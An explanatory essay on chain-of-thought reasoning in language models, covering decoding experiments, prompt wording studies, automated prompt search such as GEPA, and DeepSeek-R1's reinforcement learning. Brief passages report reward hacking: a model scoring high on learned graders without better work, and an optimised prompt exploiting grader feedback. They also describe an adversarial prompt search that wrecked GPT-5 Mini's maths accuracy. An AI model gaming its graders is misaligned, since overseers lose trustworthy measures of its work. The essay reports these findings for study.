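Wang and Zhou, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024), tested whether models would reason without even a five-word instruction. They looked at answers that a model could easily have given but normally would not.

Once a model has assigned its probabilities, the software that runs it has to pick a token. In greedy decoding it always picks the most likely. On a maths question, the most likely first token is often the beginning of a bare answer, and the model is then committed to it. Wang and Zhou changed only this selection:

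1. They gave the model a question in the form "Q: ... A:", with no examples and no instruction.
2. They took the ten most likely first tokens of the reply instead of just the top one.
3. They continued each of the ten greedily to the end, which produced ten different replies.
4. In each reply they located the final answer and computed how confident the model was of it.
5. They kept the reply with the most confident answer.

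To measure confidence, they took each token of the final answer and subtracted the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one. They then averaged over the n tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

A value near 1 means that the model strongly favoured one option over all others, and a value near 0 means that it favoured two almost equally.

One test question asks how much Kylar pays for 16 glasses if each costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. When the large version of PaLM-2, Google's successor to PaLM, started with the most likely first token, it answered $60, with a confidence of 0.029. Several other first tokens also led to $60. When it started with the tenth most likely token, it worked through the calculation: 16 glasses at full price cost $80, the discount on eight of them is $16, so Kylar pays $64. This answer is correct,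 and the model's confidence in it was 0.994.

The pattern usually held across the first 100 questions of GSM8K, where the reply with the most confident answer contained step-by-step reasoning 88% of the time. Choosing the reply that was most probable as a whole got only 37% of these questions right, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing the reply with the most confident answer. Ordinary random sampling also failed to produce the reasoning, because the first token was nearly always the start of a direct answer.

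The next table compares greedy decoding with this method for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. The year test asks whether a celebrity was born in an even or an odd year. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Base, greedy | Base, new method | Tuned, greedy | Tuned, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
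| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Even or odd year | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

Choosing a different first token raised the large PaLM-2 base model's score on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, without changing the weights or using the correct answers to make the selection. The instruction-tuned version scored 67.8% with greedy decoding, so the different choice of token recovered most of the gain from instruction tuning.

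Wang and Zhou's experiment is the best test of whether models could already reason step by step before anyone asked them to. They could on simple problems, but struggled on harder ones. In one task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it. With two people, the method raised the large PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four, accuracy rose only from 48% to 55%, because the model lost track of the coin. On long sums, the model worked from left to right and ignored the order of operations. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning was usually among the model's ten replies when it took one or two steps, but was hard to find when it took three or more. They concluded that written examples do teach the model a procedure on tasks like these.

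The result also leaves open where the ability came from. PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023, when the web already contained plenty of material about step-by-step prompts, so the models could have learned the technique from their training text even though the prompt gave them no help. The original GPT-3's response to a single sentence is better evidence on this point, though a less direct test.

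### When the instruction stops helping

If a model already works in steps, asking it to do so should make no difference. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report published in June 2025, tested this on eight commercial models. It used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One told it to answer directly without explanation, another told it to think step by step, and the third contained only the question.

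Telling the five ordinary models to think, rather than to answer directly, raised each one's average score. The gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a gain that was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Replies took 35% to 600% longer.

Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right all 25 times, which revealed a drawback that a single trial would have hidden. By this measure, step-by-step reasoning improved Claude Sonnet 3.5's performance by 10.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2%. It helped with difficult questions but occasionally caused errors on easy ones that the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

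The three reasoning models gained little from being prompted to reason step by step. Average scores rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini but fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replies took 20 to 80% longer.

Even the gains of the ordinary models overstate what the instruction adds in normal use, because they were measured against a prompt that forbade explanation. Most of these models wrote out some reasoning by default, and Meincke and colleagues found that asking those models to think step by step had little effect. The 13.5% therefore mostly measures the harm done by telling a model not to reason.

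The Wharton study's figures are not directly comparable with PaLM's 39-point gain in 2022, because doctoral-level science questions depend on knowledge as well as calculation, and a model can guess on a multiple-choice test. The comparison between conditions within the Wharton study is stronger evidence that the models had come to reason step by step by default.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models written descriptions of household scenes and asked where things were. They tested each question with both a direct prompt and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. On questions that required imagining the scene from another viewpoint, the reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 32 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16. When the models had to return a description of the scene in a strict data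 format, the reasoning prompt caused most of the open models to break the format.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues also saw a small model get worse when it wrote out steps. But Qwen2.5-7B differs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in age and training as well as size, so these two results can't show that size was the reason. Pan and colleagues left dedicated reasoning models for later work. Their results do show that the instruction to write out steps can still matter a great deal for a recent model on an unfamiliar kind of problem, at least compared with asking for a direct answer.

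### Scale, post-training or web text

Scale explains why writing out steps became useful. Worked examples lowered PaLM's score on GSM8K by about one point at 8 billion parameters but raised it by 39 points at 540 billion. PaLM's three sizes were trained on the same text, so by the strict definition this change is an effect of scale alone.

Scale alone is a poor explanation of why models now reason step by step by default, because in PaLM-2 it improved the reasoning without making it the default. The large PaLM-2 could reason through school maths problems, but as a base model it often answered without showing any reasoning. On the question about birth years, larger versions did no better than smaller ones with greedy decoding, although they were almost always right with Wang and Zhou's method.

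Post-training made models more likely to reason step by step by default. Wang and Zhou note that instruction tuning used many worked solutions, and that in tuned models most of the step-by-step replies had moved up to the first few candidates. Tuning may also have improved other things, such as the form of the answers, so Mistral-7B's rise from 9.9% to 31.2% on GSM8K may not be due entirely to step-by-step reasoning. Still, comparing the same model before and after tuning gives better evidence of tuning's effect than comparing a model from 2022 with one from 2025. Reinforcement learning has since made reasoning models even more likely to work step by step without being asked.

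It is plausible but largely untested that recent web text leads base models to reason step by step without being prompted. Wang and Zhou suspected that base models answer directly because most questions in their training text are easy, and they found that correct reasoning was more common on the kinds of task that such text contains. If a base model's default behaviour follows its training text, one trained on recent web pages should reason in steps unprompted. A fair test would be to train two base models of the same size with the same recipe, one on text from before 2022 and one on later text, and compare how far down each model's ranking of possible first tokens the first one that leads to step-by-step reasoning appears. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of a current base model's tendency to reason in steps comes from its size.

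Present evidence suggests that scale gave models most of their ability to reason step by step, and that post-training gave them most of their tendency to do so without being asked. The human contribution, a written prompt, was small, inexpensive and public from the start. Any lab with a large enough model could use the technique on the day the paper appeared, but labs with only small models gained little from it.

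## Prompt wording, tuned by people and by models

Kojima and colleagues raised GPT-3's score by adding one sentence to the prompt, but the gain depended on the exact words. Users have since collected many similar tricks, such as saying please or telling the model it is an expert in physics. If scale makes models better at understanding what people want, these tricks should matter less. Models can also now write and test prompts themselves, which could make human skill with wording unnecessary even where wording still matters.

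### How much the wording changes

In March 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the effect of politeness in prompts (*Prompting Science Report 1*). They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question."

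Saying "please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, for no obvious reason. The effects on individual questions cancelled out across all 198. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the polite prompt, but only under one of three scoring rules.

The choice of scoring rule affected the scores more than politeness did. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 47% of the questions if it had to be right in a majority of 100 attempts, 36% if it had to be right in 90, and 30% if it had to be right in all of them. Guessing would give 25%. Removing the sentence that told GPT-4o how to format its answer lowered the strictest score by 8.6 points but made no reliable difference to the most lenient one, so that sentence seems to have made the answers more consistent without adding to the model's knowledge. Both models date from 2024 and neither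 is a reasoning model.

*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025), a review for life scientists, lists two studies that suggest telling a model it is an expert does little to improve its answers to factual questions. In a third study, role-play raised scores on a reasoning test from 53.5% to 63.8%. The review also includes small tests of ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. In one test, with a single task and ten trials, accuracy at identifying a protocol rose from 0% to 100% when the task came before the background text instead of after it. This shows that order can still matter for recent models, but the test is too small to show how often it does.

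Long lists of instructions cause more trouble than tone does. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to twenty instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required heading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when it received one at a time and 60% when it received twenty. GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. Some of the combinations were impossible for a model of any size to follow, since a reply in JSON, a strict data format, can't also contain ordinary headings.

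### Instructions that vendors now advise dropping

Developers of reasoning models now tell customers to write shorter prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against copying every instruction from an older prompt. Older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models "needed more help staying on track", but with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can make answers mechanical or steer the model away from a better approach. A companion page recommends cutting step-by-step guidance, unless the product requires a certain path, and definitions of the output format, which developers can instead enforce through OpenAI's software.

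Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company also removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) of its coding tool, Claude Code, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Opus 5 already checks its own work, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reminders to double-check that were written for earlier models make it check too much.

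These are companies' accounts of their own models, and they don't show whether scale or post-training made the instructions unnecessary. The closest thing to a comparison by model size is Product Compass' newsletter *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, which draws on prompts captured from Claude Code. It reports that the prompt for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830, while the smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including rules such as "don't write comments". The larger models may follow such conventions without being told because of their size, or because Anthropic trained them to.

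Training is a plausible explanation because it has replaced prompting before. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan argue that researchers repeatedly discover a useful behaviour by prompting, build it into training and then stop calling it prompting. One of their examples is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Developers then train the model on the revised answers, so users no longer have to supply the principles.

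Vendors still give prompting advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, includes sections on clarity, examples and marking the parts of a prompt with tags. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes patterns for controlling the length of replies and how much the model takes on. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* offers starter prompts for behaviours the company has observed in its GPT-6.2 models. Most of the instructions vendors want to drop explain how to do a task. But users still have to tell the model which result they want, because even a more capable model can't always guess it.

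### Searching for a prompt by its score

In prompt search, a model proposes prompts, a program scores each one on problems with known answers, and the model uses the scores to propose better ones. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version called OPRO. At each step, the model received a list of earlier prompts sorted by score and a few sample problems, then wrote up to eight new prompts. The program scored these and added them to the list.

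"Large Language Models as Optimizers" used OPRO to find an instruction for PaLM-2's large base model on GSM8K, a test of school maths. The model scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step." A longer instruction that asked for the same thing scored only 58.8%. OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," scored 80.2%, and "Break this down" scored 79.9%. These instructions mean nearly the same thing to a person, so trial and error worked better than judgement for choosing between them.

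The quality of the model that writes the prompts matters too. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that small models have limited ability to optimise prompts. But a stronger model does not always write the better prompt. PaLM-2 scored 74.5% with GPT-4's best instruction, lower than with GPT-3.5's best.

### How GEPA learns from failures

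It is hard to tell from a score alone what went wrong, so Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also gave the model the full text of its attempts and any explanation that the grading program produced. Their method improves all the prompts in a system without changing the model's weights. The system may call a model several times, for example once to write a search query and again to answer the question.

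People first provide a simple starting prompt for each call, a set of example tasks, a way to score the results and a limit on the number of attempts. GEPA sets some of the tasks aside for comparing candidates, then repeats the following loop:

1. It selects one candidate from its pool, which at first contains only the starting version, and picks one of that candidate's prompts to change.
2. It runs the candidate on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools and its outputs. It also records the score and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
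3. A model reads the current prompt together with these records, works out which parts of the prompt contributed to the failures and writes a new version.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it if the average score has not risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the new version to the pool and scores it on all the tasks set aside in advance.

When the attempts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on those tasks.

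The way GEPA selects candidates in the first step keeps the search from getting stuck. GEPA keeps any candidate that is best on at least one task, unless another candidate does at least as well on every task and better on some. Suppose that prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves tasks 3 and 4, and prompt C solves tasks 2 and 3. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does and more. A is among the best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA selects A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has the lower average, but only B solves task 4, and its instructions may be useful later. On four tests, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the candidate with the best average.

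The table compares GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser that chooses worked examples as well as instructions. All figures are percentages and come from tests on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
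| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each test, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, compared with 59.1% for the best earlier optimiser. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 62.0% with prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for its own use.

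These results don't mean that prompt search can replace reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, though its six-point lead amounts to only about two of the test's 30 problems.

GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where the starting prompt left out something important. For the second search on HotpotQA, the starting prompt was only an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA added that the query should find documents the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A person who knew the system could have written these instructions, so part of the gain came from the starting prompt being incomplete.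 GEPA worked out what was missing from failures.

Qwen3 8B is about as small as the smallest Llama 2 model in *Revisiting OPRO*, yet it improved its own prompts. Better training or GEPA's more detailed feedback may explain that, since more parameters can't.

### Whether stronger models gain less

Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of instructions once, grouping related items and stating which take priority in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewriting raised the share that GPT-5-mini followed by 11.0 percentage points and the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed by 3.3 points, but made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself. On lists of twenty, small models gained more than large models from the same company. Claude Haiku gained 9 points while Opus lost 2, Gemini Flash-Lite gained 7 while Pro lost 1, and GPT-5-nano gained 6 while GPT-5.5 gained 4. This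 comparison was run only once, but it agrees with *PRIME* (2026), in which a structured prompt for algorithmic problems gave smaller models larger relative gains, although the same improvement in points is a larger relative gain for a model that starts from a lower score.

Even good models have plenty of room to improve on chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six prompt optimisers, including GEPA, on eight models. Four models improved significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%. No method raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna, which began at 31.7%. One method, which added solved puzzles to the prompt, lowered Luna's score to 23.2% but raised Flash Lite's by 6 points.

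How much a model reasons may explain this better than how strong it is. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens for each move and Muse Spark 1.2 about 8,200, and neither improved significantly. The other six models either answered in about 15 tokens or chose from a list of moves, and four of them improved. Good advice in the prompt may partly make up for reasoning the model doesn't do. But two of the weaker models also gained nothing significant, so the amount of reasoning can't fully explain the results.

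Evidence from the newest models is thinner. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant gain from four kinds of prompt search on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash, which had already solved all 60 of their competition maths problems. But GEPA raised gpt-6's score on a financial analysis task from 0.70 to 0.84. The size of that gain is uncertain because their main tests used only 20 problems each, and they also report a score of 0.89 for the gpt-6 prompt.

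Reflection on failures can still help a strong model. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 300 telecom customer-service tasks that GPT-4o had failed. GPT-5.1 solved 14.7% of them without reasoning and 83.3% with reasoning set to high. Adding one reflection step, which produced guidance for the individual task, raised this to 98.3%. Because the guidance was task-specific, the result provides little evidence about whether a better general prompt would help.

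### People still decide what counts as better

Models can now find the right words for a prompt, the part of prompt engineering that once seemed to need a knack. People still design the loop, collect the examples and write the scoring program. They often have to repeat some of this work, because a prompt that suits one task or model may not suit another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that revisions that help on one benchmark frequently fail on another. In the chess study, the prompt that helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models perform worse.

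The score needs the most care because the search will exploit any flaw in it. When Yang and Li read GEPA's prompt for gpt-6, they found that it included rules reconstructed from the grader's feedback. Removing those rules lowered the score by 0.035 points, so a quarter of the gain had come from satisfying the grader. The rest came from clearer instructions for the task.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the score that GEPA uses to improve prompts, so that it searched for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt contained irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils. The model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer. Ordinary users are unlikely to write such a harmful prompt by accident, but a reasoning model was still vulnerable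 to it.

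## Long reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

The solutions that PaLM wrote in 2022 were a few sentences long and went straight from question to answer. People working on a hard problem check their results, abandon approaches that fail and try others. Researchers at first used separate models and programs to add these habits. Some trained a second model, a verifier, to score finished solutions, then had the first model write many solutions and kept the one with the best score. The GSM8K record that PaLM narrowly beat in 2022 depended on a verifier. Other researchers trained graders to score each step, and others wrote tree-search programs, which extend a partial solution in several ways and drop the weak branches.

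A reasoning model checks its own work and backtracks within a single long text. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024 but disclosed little about how it trained the model. The Chinese lab DeepSeek matched o1 within months and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The paper's central experiment produced R1-Zero, a model that learned to check its own work without being trained on examples of checking.

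### One round of training

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. A short template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, but gave no advice on how to reason.

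The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same question. One round goes like this:

1. The model answers each question 16 times. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program grades every attempt. For maths it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Using the tags properly earns a separate reward.
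3. For each question, the training software works out how far each attempt's reward was above or below the average of the 16.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.
5. The updated model answers new questions.

DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times. Each update used 512 attempts, 16 for each of 32 questions, so the model learned from about 5.3 million graded attempts.

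The quantity in the third step is the advantage. If r_i is the reward of attempt i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, ignoring the reward for tags. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weights. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

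Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the program grades only the final answer. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, even though DeepSeek never rewarded it directly.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. The software maximises

average of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

where ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio within a set range, so pushing a good answer's probability beyond the range brings no further credit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference copy every 400 updates, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run.

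PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partial answer. This prediction is hard because the model may later contradict what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation, but GRPO may not be essential. When DeepSeek compared the two on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its default settings, but almost as well once the researchers tuned one setting.

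### What changed during training

On AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. The starting score probably understates V3-Base's maths ability, since base models often format answers incorrectly. DeepSeek's instruction-tuned version of V3-Base scored 39.2%.

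Memorised problems can't explain the rise. V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, so it could have included discussions of the 2024 AIME, and DeepSeek concedes its filter could not catch paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after July 2024, compared with 43.2% for the instruction-tuned V3.

The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found they became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model's own development, but at update 8,200 it also doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped as a result. This human decision contributed to the late improvement,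 and perhaps to the late rise of "wait".

The run took about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000. Neither figure includes training the base model, V3-Base, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. That is roughly ten times as much as GPT-3 took.

### What DeepSeek dropped and what it still designed

DeepSeek did not use learned graders for reasoning problems, either to score whole answers or to score single steps. It had observed that in long training runs a model learns to get high scores from such graders without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the graders to prevent this would have required more computation and complicated the process. In one DeepSeek run that used a grader trained to judge helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests got worse.

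R1-Zero also needed no tree search. A search program or a vote over many answers uses extra computation according to a rule that people set, whereas DeepSeek's models write more on hard problems than on easy ones, though DeepSeek still saw them reason too long about simple questions.

People still chose the problems, wrote the grading programs and set the limits on length. The data for R1, the version DeepSeek built for the public, contained 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

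R1 also involved far more handwork than R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. Annotators rewrote some of that reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. The first intermediate version, trained on this small data set, scored only 59.0% on AIME. After further reinforcement learning and training on about 800,000 more examples, the final R1 scored 79.8%, hardly above R1-Zero, but followed instructions much better. R1 often reasons in the first person because DeepSeek wanted it to. The paper warns that its vivid style of thinking reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence.

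### Simple reward or major invention

One reading of R1-Zero is that computation replaced hand design. DeepSeek concludes that the model needed hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation, rather than large numbers of human solutions. This is close to what Sutton recommended in *The Bitter Lesson*.

On the other reading, the training procedure is the invention. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning models performed as if they had been pre-trained with about ten times the computation. This compute-equivalent gain is a rough figure, and Epoch AI has since noted that labs publish too little about their post-training computation to establish a reliable trend. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about the same size for chain-of-thought prompting, which needed no extra training, though they used different tests and older models.

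DeepSeek did not design R1-Zero's backtracking by hand, but by the strict definition the technique did not come from scale alone, because V3-Base needed a new kind of training before it would backtrack reliably. People no longer had to supply a set of reasoning methods, but they did have to supply a reward. How much the reward taught the model depends on what V3-Base could already do.

### Counting success within many attempts

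Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of passing it at k = 256.

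Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models. On a test of ten problems, for example, a base model might solve each problem 5% of the time, while a trained model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the base model would score 5% and the trained model 54%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would score nearly 100% and the trained model 60%.

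Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. They tested open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the trained version always scored higher on single attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base model matched and then exceeded the trained version's score. On one set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

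The trained models could solve almost no problems that the base models couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce, but had somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. They also compared six training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. All six fell more than 40 points short of the base model's score at 256 attempts, and their shortfalls differed by little more than a point.

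Other work agrees on the main point. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found something similar for factual questions, which require little reasoning. The trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256, so training had mostly made it easier for the models to recall facts they already knew. Several studies reviewed in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also found backtracking and self-checking in base models.

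### Getting the same answers without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good answers more likely, a better way of choosing among a base model's answers should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method that favours complete answers that the base model rates as highly probable. The model writes part of an answer, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The software then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on how probable each is as a whole. This process repeats many times, without checking whether the answer is correct.

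Looking at whole answers matters because the most likely first word may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose that half of a model's answers begin with B and split evenly between two continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 25%. Another 40% begin with A and all continue in the same way. A rule that sharpens the choice one token at a time favors B, while Karan and Du's method favors A because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

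The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. "Low temperature" is the common setting that makes a model favour more likely tokens at every step. The last column shows its results after GRPO training on maths problems.

| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
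| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

On MATH500 the method achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO, and low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of it. Much of the apparent effect of training in such comparisons therefore comes from running the base model at a poorly chosen temperature. However, the method needs more computation for every question, because it generates almost nine times as many tokens.

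The result is weaker evidence about R1-Zero, because the GRPO-trained model in this experiment had hardly learned long reasoning. Its answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 before training. Karan and Du showed that sampling can match a short training run on a small model, but nobody has shown that it can raise V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, as R1-Zero's training did.

### Why the measure is disputed

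In maths, pass@k counts a right answer even if the model reached it by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 difficult GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses were not the main explanation for the base model's correct answers, although these samples are small. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

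It is harder to say how many attempts a model may take and still count as having an ability. Given enough attempts, a program that typed random tokens would produce a correct proof of anything provable. Yue and colleagues answer that their base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a lab to run. But a user who asks once will almost never get the right answer from a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, and asking more times helps only if there is some way to recognise the right answer.

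Occasional success at individual steps is also less useful on longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten difficult steps, and a base model gets each right 10% of the time. It completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown it completing the whole task. School maths problems are too short to show this effect clearly.

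The limit on response length further complicates the measure. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a base model may fail only because it runs out of tokens before finishing. The paper therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. Eight attempts may be too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. On the 29 GSM8K problems, the untrained model's pass rate was 78% after eight attempts and 100% after 64, so about a fifth of them could have looked like new knowledge. Even with this generous test, the paper found that training helped models finish and answer more reliably but rarely extended what they could solve.

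### When training adds something new

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when the pre-training data contained little about the task and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard maths and programming tests cover material that is common in pre-training data, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities there. Researchers who reported large gains had used artificial tasks that were rare in pre-training.

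The second condition follows partly from how GRPO works. Problems that the model always solves or never solves have no effect on the weights. New abilities can therefore develop only from problems where a few attempts succeed, and which problems qualify changes as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a similar middle position, in which training sharpens what a model can already do well and may add new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

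This makes the choice of problems part of the technique. Somebody has to find tasks of the right difficulty and keep finding harder ones, or write software that does.

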